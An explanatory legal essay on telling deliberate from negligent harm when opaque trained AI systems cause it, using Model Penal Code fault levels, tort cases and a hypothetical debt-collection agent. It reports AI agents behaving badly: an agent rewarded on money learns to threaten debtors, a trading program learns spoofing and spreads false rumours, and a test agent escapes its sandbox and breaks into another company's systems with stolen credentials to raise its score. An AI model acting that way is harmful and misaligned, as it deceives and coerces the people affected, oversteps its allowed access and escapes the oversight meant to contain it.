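# Telling deliberate harm from negligent harm when an opaque AI system causes it

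## Trained systems nobody fully specified, and why the law grades fault

Courts, prosecutors and employers treat a person who deliberately caused harm more severely than one who caused the same harm through carelessness. The two people differ in their state of mind, and lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Judges developed these distinctions for people and later stretched them to cover companies.

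The distinction between deliberate and negligent harm is hard to apply when an opaque learned system causes the harm. Such a system is software that gets its behaviour from training on data, and its makers cannot fully specify or read its workings. A sales program may deceive a customer in a way that would count as fraud if a salesman did it, although nobody at the firm wanted the customer deceived. How much the firm's lack of intent should count in its favour depends partly on how such software comes to behave as it does.

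### How training produces behaviour

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In conventional software, a programmer writes that function. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) compares a conventional program for choosing university applicants with one that learns from data. The conventional program multiplies the test score by 10 and the grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the school, and admits the top tenth. The programmers of the second wrote only rules for learning, which it uses to derive its own way of ranking applicants from the same data and past admissions decisions.

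Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the second approach on an enormous scale. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan describes the steps in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers gather a vast body of text, choose an architecture (the overall structure of the calculation), and fill it with numbers, called weights, more or less at random. A learning algorithm then repeatedly gives the model the start of a sentence ("The cat sat on a"), compares its guess with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the guess slightly better next time. After enough repetitions, the model can predict text well, but it can't do anything else.

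That first stage is called pre-training. In the next stage, fine-tuning, people supply examples of good answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to fit them. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the model produces an attempt, a reward function scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour attempts that scored well.

The reward matters for questions of fault because it is where a developer defines success in numbers. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, distinguish two words that people outside the field treat as synonyms. An *objective* is the mathematical function used in training, while a *goal* is what the developers want from the model overall, which they cannot write directly in mathematics. Some gap between the two is normal and not a sign of bad faith.

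People still choose the data, the reward, which inputs and outputs to filter, and how long to test before release. So even when nobody specified a harmful behaviour, several people may have made choices that raised or lowered its chances.

### Three meanings of "opaque"

Lawyers who write about AI tend to use "opaque" or "black box" for several different properties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is preparing a legal statement on AI harms under English private law, separates some of them. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the taskforce's draft defines AI as autonomous technology, and breaks autonomy into an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opacity of reasoning, and a user's limited ability to control the output. Courts will need to distinguish unpredictability from opacity, and both from a property that Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons describes,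 which is that nobody determined or programmed the outputs in advance.

So "opaque" can mean that nobody specified the behaviour, that nobody can read the workings, or that nobody can predict the outputs. These come apart more easily than one might expect. Take another of Bathaee's examples, a program that predicts how fast people run a mile:

Predicted time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

The algorithm finds the values of A, B and C that give the smallest error on past runners. Nobody specified those values, but anyone can read them and work out the prediction for a new runner. In contrast, a programmer who writes a chess program with a hand-written scoring formula has specified every rule, but may not know what move the program will play until it runs.

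A deep neural network is much harder to interpret than either because it spreads each decision over thousands of artificial neurons, none of which holds a distinct part of the reasoning. Its failures can still be quite regular. If a model insults one customer in 200, a tester can expect about 500 insults in 100,000 conversations without knowing why they happen.

Each of these properties complicates a different part of the inquiry into fault. If nobody specified the behaviour, no line of code instructs the system to do the harmful thing. If nobody can read the system's workings, investigators struggle to establish why it did the harmful thing, though researchers are building interpretability tools to examine models' internals. Only unpredictability bears directly on whether anyone could have expected the harm.

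Bathaee moves rather quickly from the second property to the third. He argues that since people cannot follow a black box's reasoning, its creators may be unable to foresee what it will do, and so its behavior is weak evidence of their intent. That argument may hold for a single surprising output, but it is much weaker for a pattern that shows up in testing, because people can observe and count the pattern without understanding its cause.

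### Who might have to answer for it

US and English courts do not treat software as a legal person, so a claimant or prosecutor has to bring the case against a human being or a company. The first candidate is the developer, the firm that trained the model. There may be more than one developer. Cooper and colleagues point out that one firm may release a pre-trained model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may fine-tune the result.

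The deployer, the firm that puts the model to use, may know very little about what the model does on its behalf. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) describes a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000. The landlord's AI assistant emailed her an extension, and days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord says the assistant acted without its knowledge.

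Users can be defendants too. Grok Bot phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, but those subscribers remain legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

A claimant may also sue individuals inside a firm, junior or senior. Florida's 2026 consumer-protection suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). State of mind is simpler to assess in one respect when the defendant is an individual, because nobody has to decide whose mind counts, as they would with a company.

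### What turns on the grade of fault

In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or, for a human being, prison. The prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including the state of mind where the offence requires one. In a civil case the injured person usually wants compensation and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence in the US and the balance of probabilities in England. Many US states require a middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for punitive damages. A jury that thinks a manager probably knew of a danger can therefore find for the claimant on that point and still have to acquit the manager of a crime.

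The same events can lead to both kinds of case. In April 2026 Florida prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, after investigators found that the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT. The state followed with a civil complaint in June, alleging that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could harm users but promoted it as safe, according to Legal Daily's *美佛罗里达州总检察长起诉OpenAI* (2026). By September the state's attorney general was proposing new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

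Lawyers commonly sort fault into four grades, from most to least serious: purpose (wanting the harm), knowledge, recklessness and negligence (failing to take reasonable care). The grade can decide whether there is a crime. For example, someone who makes a false statement they honestly believe does not commit fraud, however much money the listener loses.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, applies this to a company that lets an autonomous system write to investors. In the paper's example, quoted by PPC Land, "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent", so no employee knew of the false statements. An offence that requires knowledge is then hard to prove, even though investors read the same falsehoods a dishonest executive might have written.

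In civil law, the grade of fault can decide whether the injured person has any claim. *George v. Jordan Marsh Company* (1971), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, is an example. A woman sued a store and two of its employees over their attempts to collect her son's debt from her. She alleged that they claimed she had guaranteed the debt when they knew she had not, and that they harassed her with late-evening calls and threatening bills until she had a heart attack. Her lawyer asked them to stop because the calls were damaging her health. She alleged that they continued and that she had a second heart attack.

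She faced an 1897 decision that barred claims for fright caused by negligence, and for any illness the fright brought on, unless something had also injured the person from outside. Two years later the same court, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, refused to let a plaintiff escape that rule by calling the negligence gross and alleging that the defendant *ought* to have known what would follow. Holmes left open whether the rule would apply if the defendant had actually foreseen and intended the harm. In 1971 the court held that the rule does not protect a defendant who, by extreme and outrageous conduct, intentionally causes severe distress that leads to bodily harm. As the law then stood, she could sue over the calls and her heart attacks if the collectors had meant to distress her, but not if they had merely been careless.

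The judges assumed her allegations were true, since the only issue was whether they amounted to a claim. At trial, the jury found for the store, as the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Irenee George, Jr. vs. Jordan Marsh Co* (1974) records.

The state's highest court has since moved this line. In *Agis v. Howard Johnson Company*, it extended the claim to reckless conduct and to distress without bodily harm, according to Lexplug's summary. In 1978 it abandoned the 1897 rule, so a heart attack that follows a fright caused by negligence can now support a claim there. But the old distinction partly survives. Ramakrishnan notes that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely emotional or financial injury only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone under existing negligence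 doctrine. He wants courts to widen the duty of care to close that gap.

The grade of fault affects how much a claimant can recover, and from whom. Compensatory damages cover the loss. American courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but generally reserve them for malice, fraud or reckless indifference to other people's rights. However, liability policies commonly exclude injury that the insured expected or intended, and California's insurance code bars cover for a wilful act while allowing it for negligence. A claimant who proves intention may therefore win a larger award but lose the insurer's money to pay it, which is one reason to plead negligence even where the facts suggest something worse.

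Defences also vary with the grade of fault. In many states a careless defendant can reduce the damages by showing that the claimant was careless too, but a defendant who meant the harm often cannot. The federal debt collection statute lets a collector escape liability by proving that a violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error that occurred despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. A 2025 California statute that Ramakrishnan cites prohibits defendants in civil cases from pleading that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove whatever grade of fault the claim requires.

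### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a firm develops and deploys a debt-collection agent, a program that talks with debtors on its own. The firm trains the agent with a reward based only on the money recovered. The agent learns to threaten some debtors with arrest, in the sense that training strengthens whatever behavior brings in payments. One debtor, frightened by such a threat, has a heart attack.

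The agent holds 200,000 conversations a month. That is a plausible volume: an Indian AI debt-collection platform exposed 315,000 call recordings through a security flaw, as David (2026), in *AI Debt Collection Flaws*, reports. Three groups of employees at the invented firm each knew something relevant:

- Before release, testers read 400 transcripts and saw 2 threats.
- After release, the complaints desk logged 30 reports of threats.
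- The engineers knew that the reward counted only money.

No single employee knew all three facts.

Two threats in 400 transcripts is a rate of 0.5%, or about 1,000 threats a month if the transcripts were a fair sample of what came later. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 0.06% to 1.8%, or about 120 to 3,600 threats a month. Nobody could have known in advance which debtors would receive them, let alone which one would fall ill. The 30 complaints look low compared with any of these figures. Perhaps the threats became rarer after release, or most recipients never complained.

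If a human collector had made the threats, the inquiry would start with what he said, what he wanted, and what he knew about the person he threatened. Here the threats came from software that nobody told to make them, and what the firm's people knew was spread across three places. The question is whether anyone intended the threats, knew about them, risked them, or merely overlooked them.

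## Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

American lawyers usually sort these possibilities with section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, completed in 1962. The Code has no legal force of its own. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that section 2.02 is mainly for legislatures. It gives them four defined terms to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The Pennsylvania General Assembly enacted the definitions almost word for word. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. Congress never adopted the Code, so federal statutes still use a looser vocabulary.

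A crime has elements, which can be conduct, surrounding circumstances or results, and section 2.02 defines fault for each kind. This matters because a person can know one thing and merely risk another. Suppose a statute made it a crime to cause severe distress by threatening someone with arrest over a debt for which nobody can be arrested. The threat is the conduct, the impossibility of arrest is a circumstance, and the distress is a result. For a human collector, the four levels work out like this:

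| Level | The threat | No arrest is possible | The debtor's distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He means to make a threat | He knows, believes or hopes so | He wants to cause it |
| Knowledge | He is aware that his words are a threat | He is aware of it | He is practically certain that he will cause it |
| Recklessness | He is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that his words are a threat, and goes ahead | He is aware of such a risk that it is so, and goes ahead | He is aware of such a risk of causing it, and goes ahead |
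| Negligence | He should be aware of that risk | He should be aware of that risk | He should be aware of that risk |

For recklessness and negligence, ignoring the risk or failing to notice it must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, point out that the size of the risk does not separate the two levels. The difference is that the reckless person sees the risk and the negligent person doesn't.

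If a statute names no state of mind, recklessness is enough under section 2.02. Proof of a more serious state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so a prosecutor who needs to show recklessness can do so by proving purpose.

These definitions are harder to apply to a firm that uses software. A human collector who tells a debtor she will be arrested knows that he is making a threat, because he is the one talking. If a program talks to her instead, the firm's employees have only trained it, released it and kept it running, so the threat is a result of their conduct (unless a court counts the program's messages as the firm's own acts). Awareness is enough for knowledge of conduct, but knowledge of a result requires practical certainty that it will follow. Using a program to talk to debtors may therefore make it harder to prove that the firm acted knowingly.

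### Changing one fact at a time

The differences between the levels are easier to see if we imagine one manager in the debt-collection case deciding whether to release the agent, and change only what she knows and wants.

Suppose she reads the two threatening transcripts, notices that both debtors paid within the hour, and adds a bonus to the reward for conversations in which the debtor mentions the police. She now has purpose as to the threats, even if she only wanted the money, because she chose threats as the way to get it. Reserving them for debtors who refuse to pay would not change this, since under the *Model Penal Code* a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. She does not have purpose as to the heart attack, because she gains nothing from it.

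In a version of the case without the bonus, she would prefer that the agent made no threats. She has read the transcripts and estimated from them that it will make about 1,000 threats a month, but she releases it anyway because the quarter is ending. If practical certainty that unidentified people will be threatened counts as knowledge, she knows that her decision will cause the threats.

Now suppose she never saw the transcripts. An engineer tells her that an earlier version threatened people, that the retrained one may still do it, and that nobody has checked. A check would take an afternoon, but she releases the agent without one. If the risk is substantial, she is reckless, because she is aware of it and has no good reason to take it, even though she isn't practically certain that the agent will threaten anyone.

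If the engineer says nothing and she doesn't ask, she is at most negligent. The amount of testing she ordered then matters. If 0.5% of the agent's transcripts contain a threat, a team that reads 400 has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A team that reads 50 has only a 22% chance, so it would probably see none and honestly believe that the agent doesn't make threats.

Reading only 50 transcripts might be negligent in a civil claim but not criminally negligent. The debtor's lawyer has to show that a reasonable firm would have read more, while a prosecutor has to show a gross deviation from reasonable care. Releasing the agent with no testing, after choosing a reward that counts only money, comes much closer to a gross deviation. Section 2.02 doesn't quantify "gross", so juries have to judge it case by case. English law has a similar distinction in manslaughter, where carelessness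 must be bad enough for the jury to consider it criminal.

Another rule in the *Model Penal Code* affects the manager who read the transcripts. Where an offence requires knowledge that a particular fact exists, a person has that knowledge if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes it does not. This rule also covers some cases of wilful blindness. New Jersey's legislature included the high-probability test in its definition of knowledge but kept "practically certain" for results, as Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) shows.

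The difference between facts and results could matter a great deal for trained models. The agent's tendency to threaten debtors is a fact about it today, while a threat it makes next month would be a result of leaving it running. If a legislature made it a crime to deploy an agent knowing that it tends to issue unlawful threats, the two transcripts would be strong evidence of the manager's knowledge. If the crime were knowingly causing distress, the prosecutor would have to argue that the manager knew distress was practically certain to result.

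### Accepting a harm or trusting that it won't happen

Most continental European legal systems have no separate category of recklessness. Giannini and Kwik describe a two-part scheme of intent (*dolus*) and negligence (*culpa*), in which courts must classify all conscious risk-taking as one or the other. A person who doesn't know whether the harm will happen but accepts it if it does acts with *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent. A person who sees the possibility but unreasonably dismisses it or fails to take it seriously acts with conscious negligence.

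Of two managers who have read the same transcripts, one might think, "Some people will get scared, and we can live with that," and the other, "The content filter will catch those." A continental court could find that the first manager intended the harm and that the second was negligent. In Germany, that difference could decide whether there was a crime at all, because German law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so. Under section 2.02, both managers may be reckless, since each saw a substantial risk and went ahead. The second manager's best defence would be that she trusted the filter so much that she no longer thought the risk was substantial, and she would have to explain why.

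It can be hard to tell whether anyone at a company "accepted" a harm, because the only evidence may be that the release went ahead. Giannini and Kwik note that some scholars would look instead at how large a risk the person knew about. Knowingly taking a grave risk would count as intent, and knowingly taking a minor one as negligence. That approach seems easier to apply when the main evidence is a test report and nobody wrote down how they felt about it.

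### Intent in American tort law

Intent in tort is broader than purpose in the *Model Penal Code* because it includes harm that the defendant didn't want but knew would follow. The standard teaching case is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a lawn chair a few feet and sat in it. Ruth Garratt, who was about to sit where the chair had been, fell and broke her hip. The trial judge accepted Brian's account that he then noticed her and tried to move the chair back under her, but was too small to do it in time. The judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed her claim.

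The higher court sent the case back because the boy could be liable even if he meant no harm. He had the intent that battery requires if he knew with substantial certainty, when he moved the chair, that Garratt would try to sit where it had been. The trial judge then found that he had known this, and Garratt recovered $11,000.

The Supreme Court of Washington took its test from the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, which judges often follow although it doesn't bind them. Under the comment it quoted, someone who realises that an act carries "a very grave risk" of harm may be negligent or even reckless but does not have intent. So a 60% chance of harm is not enough for intent in tort, and on most readings neither is 90%. The second and third Restatements kept purpose and substantial certainty as alternative forms of intent. Similarly, a jury in an English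 criminal case may find intention where the defendant knew that the harm was virtually certain, whether or not he wanted it.

### A thousand threats and no known victim

Brian Dailey was dealing with one chair and one woman, while the manager who read the transcripts is dealing with 200,000 conversations a month. A threat in any one conversation is far from certain, with an estimated chance of 1 in 200, but she can be almost completely certain that somebody will receive one during the month. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, she should expect 120 threats. If the conversations are independent, the chance of a month with none is then about 1 in 10^52. Under the same assumption, even a rate of 1 in 67,000 would give a 95% chance of at least one threat.

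The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this statistical knowledge and discusses it at length in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (Boston University Law Review, *Volume 92, Number 1*, 2012). He was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the newest Restatement volume on battery and similar wrongs (American Law Institute, *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*, 2026). He distinguishes statistical knowledge from individualised knowledge, such as a driver's knowledge that he is about to hit the pedestrian in front of him. In his view, knowing that an activity will injure somebody is not in itself as blameworthy as knowing that an act will injure a particular person.

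The usual argument for this view relies on car cases such as the "(mythical)" Ford Pinto that Simons uses in *Negligence*. The manufacturer discovers that strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $11 each and prevent 180 burn deaths and 180 serious burn injuries. Each vehicle carries roughly a 1 in 69,000 chance of a preventable death, but some deaths across the fleet are almost certain. The repairs would cost $137.5 million, or about $760,000 for each death avoided, ignoring the injuries. Someone who thinks the manufacturer should obviously pay can still see this as a dispute about reasonable care.

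The problem would remain after the repairs, because people will die in even the best car anyone can build, and its maker knows this. If that knowledge amounted to intent, the maker of the safest car on the market would be an intentional killer, and so would a contractor who takes every precaution while digging a long tunnel.

American courts have mostly avoided that conclusion by requiring more than knowledge that somebody will be hurt. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1997), a federal court in Maryland rejected a battery claim from a man who blamed his lung cancer on second-hand smoke. The manufacturer surely knew that its cigarettes would send smoke towards non-smokers, but it did not know with substantial certainty that the smoke would touch any particular one. The third Restatement's general volume on physical harm recommends a similar limit, under which the defendant must know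 that the harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area.

It is also unclear how many threats to count together when deciding whether the manager knew that harm would result. Suppose, for illustration, that one threat in 10,000 triggers a heart attack. At 1,000 threats a month, the chance that the agent causes at least one heart attack is about 10% in a month, 70% in a year, and over 99% in five years. A manager who planned to run the agent for five years would therefore be "practically certain" of a heart attack, even though no single conversation had become more dangerous. A prosecutor could establish knowledge for almost any small risk by counting over a long enough period.

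These are good reasons not to treat statistical knowledge as intent in general, but they are weaker where the harmful behaviour has no benefit. Cars are useful, and some people will die in crashes however the cars are built. Debt collection is also useful, but a firm can collect debts without threatening anyone with arrest. It might recover less money that way, but a court has no reason to count the proceeds of unlawful threats as a benefit.

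The firm also cannot identify its victims in advance, but that doesn't seem enough by itself to rule out knowledge. Suppose a pharmacist knows that one pill in 10,000 contains poison, and sells a million of them across the country. She doesn't know who will die, but few people would hesitate to say that she killed knowingly. Section 2.02 doesn't require her to know the victims' names. Read literally, the third Restatement's limit would still mean that she lacked intent, because her customers are neither a small class nor in one place. The limit is probably best understood as a rough way of protecting useful activities, and it fits badly when the activity isn't useful.

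So there is a decent argument that the manager who read the transcripts knowingly caused the threats, and it gets stronger the longer she leaves the agent running as complaints arrive. The argument is much weaker for the heart attack, which may never happen. It also depends on how easily the firm could have stopped the threats. If retraining would take months and might not work, the only sure remedy is to withdraw the agent altogether. That would also end its lawful uses, which then carry some weight, and the comparison with cars becomes somewhat persuasive again.

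The managers of a call centre with 500 human debt collectors can also be fairly sure that one of the collectors will threaten a debtor this month, but hardly anyone would say that the managers intend it. One difference is that a human collector can answer for his own threats, whereas with software there may be nobody who intended anything. That is a reason to want a defendant, but it isn't evidence of what the managers had in mind.

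Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would give this objection less weight. They argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a report of someone's mental state. In criminal cases, they say, the question is whether the evidence supports placing the conduct in one of the four categories. They are right that courts infer intent from circumstances, as *Garratt* allowed. But the court in *Garratt* also sent the case back for a finding on what a small boy actually knew, which suggests that his state of mind was more than a label for the outcome.

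### How specific the known risk must be

Recklessness avoids much of this trouble, because it requires neither certainty nor an identifiable victim. It is likely to be the main battleground for trained models, since a developer nearly always knows something about what can go wrong. The difficulty is that this knowledge comes in very different degrees of detail. The debt-collection manager might know any of the following:

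- Language models sometimes do things that their developers didn't want.
- Agents whose reward counts only money tend to put improper pressure on people.
- This agent threatened 2 debtors out of 400 with arrest.
- This agent will threaten a particular debtor on Tuesday.

Recklessness under the *Model Penal Code* requires the person to disregard a risk that "the material element exists or will result from his conduct". The debtor's identity, the day and the mechanism inside the model are not elements of the offence, so the manager can be reckless without knowing any of them. The two transcripts are specific enough because they show the kind of threat the statute prohibits. A general awareness that models misbehave looks too vague, since "misbehaviour" could mean a rude reply or a wrong date.

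Treating general awareness as sufficient also has a practical problem, because no developer can rule out the risk by testing. A firm that reads 5,000 transcripts and finds no threats can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.06%, which still allows up to 120 threats a month. To lower that limit to one a month, it would need to read about 600,000 transcripts, or three months of conversations, and find no threats in any of them. If knowing that something might go wrong were enough, even the most careful developer would count as aware of the risk, and the outcome would depend entirely on whether the risk was substantial and justified.

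Giannini and Kwik raise the same issue for negligence, where the dispute is over whether the person should have foreseen the specific harm or only a general risk of harm. They note that this is especially awkward for activities that always involve some risk, such as driving on a public road. Gervais and Nay warn that regulators will struggle to deal with harm from autonomous systems without reducing culpability to strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. Treating awareness of a general risk as recklessness would bring the law much closer to strict liability.

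The hard case is the manager who knows what the reward encourages but has seen no threats. A prosecutor can point out that she need not predict the agent's exact words, just as a driver with bald tyres is reckless even if he doesn't know which bend he will skid on. The defence can reply that bald tyres reliably lose grip in the wet, while many failures that researchers predict for a type of model never appear in a given product. Courts have not settled how recklessness applies to trained systems. The most defensible reading is probably that she must be aware of a risk of the kind of harm the offence covers and have some reason to connect that risk with this system. The reward could give her that reason if she understood what it was likely to produce, and so could threats from an earlier version.

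Some American courts have set a stricter test for punitive damages in product cases, requiring specific knowledge of the product's defect and its potential for harm. The two transcripts might satisfy that test, but a general understanding of money-only rewards probably would not.

Even a specific risk has to be substantial, and whether it is depends heavily on which harm is considered. A given conversation has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a threat but, on the invented figure of one heart attack per 10,000 threats, only a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a heart attack. Section 2.02 gives no minimum percentage, and the purpose of the conduct also matters. A surgeon may properly take a 10% risk of death to save a patient, but a firm would struggle to justify a 1 in 200 risk of an unlawful threat if it could easily remove that risk. English law is somewhat easier on prosecutors because it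 doesn't separately require the risk to be substantial. Since *R v G* (2003), a defendant is reckless if he was aware of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances he knew of.

In the debt-collection case as first described, a manager who had not spoken to the testers or engineers might have known only that models sometimes misbehave. She could be negligent for not asking, but she would not be reckless.

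## Proving what the developers intended

The manager in these examples is fictional, so her thoughts are part of the example. In a real case somebody has to prove what she knew and wanted, and she may well deny it. Courts usually infer a state of mind from circumstantial evidence, such as emails, memos and what the person did. If a man looks up the fatal dose of a poison, buys that much and stirs it into his uncle's tea, a jury can infer that he meant to kill his uncle even if he never confesses.

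### Bathaee's argument that intent tests fail

Bathaee thinks this method breaks down when the harm comes from an opaque learned system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software has no intent, so the only intent a court can look for belongs to the people who made or used it.
2. With conventional software, a court can infer their intent from the instructions they wrote and the effects they must have expected.
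3. Nobody writes the instructions that a learned system follows, and its makers may be unable to predict what it will do.
4. The system's conduct therefore shows little about what its makers wanted or expected.
5. So laws that require intent will rarely reach the harm it causes.

His example of conventional software comes from the trial of Michael Coscia. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld Coscia's conviction for high-speed "spoofing", which means placing orders one plans to cancel in order to mislead other traders about demand. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted a program that would act "like a decoy". The code cancelled large orders under set conditions, and the programmer could explain what the conditions were for.

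Bathaee then imagines a trading program built from neural networks. Its designer tells it only to maximise profit and gives it market data and a Twitter account. The program learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly, and to retweet news stories, some of them false, before and after its trades. The price of a share it often trades crashes, and the program makes money. The designer can truthfully say that he never asked for phantom orders or false rumours, and that he was surprised the program used Twitter that way. If the law requires that he intended to move the price, Bathaee expects that "there will almost never be any liability".

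He sees the same difficulty in laws that limit claims to intentional wrongs. Suppose a judge follows the advice of a sentencing program that was trained on racially biased decisions. A defendant who brings an equal-protection challenge under the US Constitution has to show that someone meant to discriminate, and the judge may not have.

The argument is right that a learned system's output is weak evidence of purpose, but wrong that the output is nearly all the evidence. Some of the most damaging evidence against Coscia was his programmer's testimony about what Coscia had asked for. If Coscia had asked a data scientist to *train* a decoy, the data scientist could have given almost the same testimony, even though neither of them could have interpreted the resulting network.

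Bathaee expects such testimony to be rare, and a trader who wants a decoy may well be careful to ask only for profit. But that defence is strongest when the program starts trading. After three months, the designer has had ample opportunity to see the phantom orders in his own records, so it is harder to believe that he didn't expect more.

A harder problem is that claimants may never see the evidence. In the market-manipulation suits that Bathaee discusses, the claimant has to allege facts that point to intent before she can demand the defendant's internal documents. Courts dismissed several early suits over high-speed trading at this stage. In one, the court held that influencing prices had to be the defendants' "conscious object", so it wasn't enough to allege that they knew their actions might affect prices.

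Bathaee proposes relaxing the intent requirement when a system acts without close supervision, and asking whether its creator or user was careless in training, testing or deploying it. That would allow more claims, but it would give up the distinction between deliberate and negligent harm in those cases.

### The chain-of-intention reply

A learned system still depends on human decisions. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides those decisions into five layers. People set the objective, choose the data and training methods, configure the system for a particular use, write the prompts, and monitor what happens afterwards. He concludes that the chain of intention from the objective to the output may be "more or less attenuated" but is never broken.

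Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training. A manufacturer who makes a die with only one possible result has chosen that result, but one who makes an ordinary six-sided die has chosen the odds and not any particular roll. So Hilbert would ask what the developer knew, or should have known, about the model's rare and harmful outputs.

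This is a useful correction to Bathaee, because it directs investigators to people and decisions. But a deliberate decision doesn't show that the harm was deliberate, since careless people make deliberate choices too. A driver who does 50 in a 30 zone to catch a train means to speed but doesn't mean to hit a child. It is easy to find an intentional decision somewhere in the chain, but the level of fault depends on what the person expected to result from it.

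In one of Hilbert's examples, a developer tested how well an AI agent could hack, and deliberately switched off its safety filters to measure its full ability. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into an unaffiliated company's systems, taking roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, all to get a higher test score. People chose to make the score the objective and to remove the filters, but nothing in Hilbert's account suggests that anyone wanted the break-in. Whether the testers were reckless depends on what they knew about the agent's ability to escape and how well they had tried to contain it.

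He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny that people intend the means to their chosen ends. Her point applies well to the debt-collection manager who added a bonus for mentioning the police, but not to engineers who rewarded the agent only for the money it collected and never thought about threats, because they didn't choose the agent's means.

### What each kind of evidence can show

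The reward is the first evidence to examine because it records in numbers what the developer wanted more of. A reward for the harm itself, such as the police bonus, is close to proof of purpose, while a reward for something else that happens to encourage the harm is much weaker evidence. Hilbert describes a healthcare algorithm whose designers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access to extra care. He attributes this to the choice of stand-in rather than to malice. That choice looks like possible negligence, but it would look like recklessness if a colleague had told the designers that hospitals were spending less on equally sick Black patients and they had used costs anyway.

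Decisions about training data can support almost any level of fault, depending on the reason for them. Suppose the debt-collection firm trains its agent on recordings of human collectors, and an engineer finds 300 calls in which a collector threatens someone with arrest. If he keeps them because those calls recovered more money, he has chosen threats as a way to get paid, which is evidence of purpose. If he keeps them because removing them would take a week, he is probably reckless. If he removes them, the removal still shows that he knew of the risk, but a court should hesitate to hold that against him, because doing so would leave him worse off than an engineer who never checked the recordings.

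Deleting records *after* a complaint, by contrast, suggests that somebody had something to hide, though not necessarily that they knew about the threats when they released the agent.

An overruled warning is good evidence of awareness if the decision-maker received it, understood it, and could tell from it what kind of harm to expect. "The agent threatened 2 debtors out of 400" meets that standard, but "We need two more weeks of testing" mostly doesn't. The usual inference is recklessness, although a measured rate of threats and a large number of conversations can bring it close to knowledge that some debtors will be threatened. Managers sometimes overrule warnings for good reasons, and some engineers object to every release, so a court would also want to know how the manager responded to the warning.

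Removing a safeguard can be worse than never having had one, because whoever built it must have seen the risk. Suppose a firm removes a filter that blocks any message mentioning arrest, because it also blocks harmless messages. If the firm has nothing to replace it with, the removal looks reckless. If it has tested a better filter, the removal may not even be careless. If an email shows that the firm removed the filter because the blocked messages were the profitable ones, the inference is that it acted purposely.

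Conduct after the first reports is often the easiest to prove, because complaints are dated. But what the manager learned from complaints in June only helps debtors who came later. It can't make her decision in March a knowing one, although a jury might suspect that her indifference in June was nothing new. American evidence rules generally stop claimants from using a later repair to prove fault, so that firms aren't afraid to fix things, but this protection doesn't cover a failure to repair.

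### Volkswagen, and a program that learned to pass its test

Volkswagen's engineers left unusually clear evidence of intent. They wrote software that used signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position to recognise when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

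When a car is tested for emissions on rollers, its wheels turn but its steering wheel stays almost still. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to write code that makes an engine run dirtier once the driver starts steering. To write that check, an engineer had to have the test in mind and want the car to behave differently during it. The code was therefore strong evidence of purpose, even before anyone testified.

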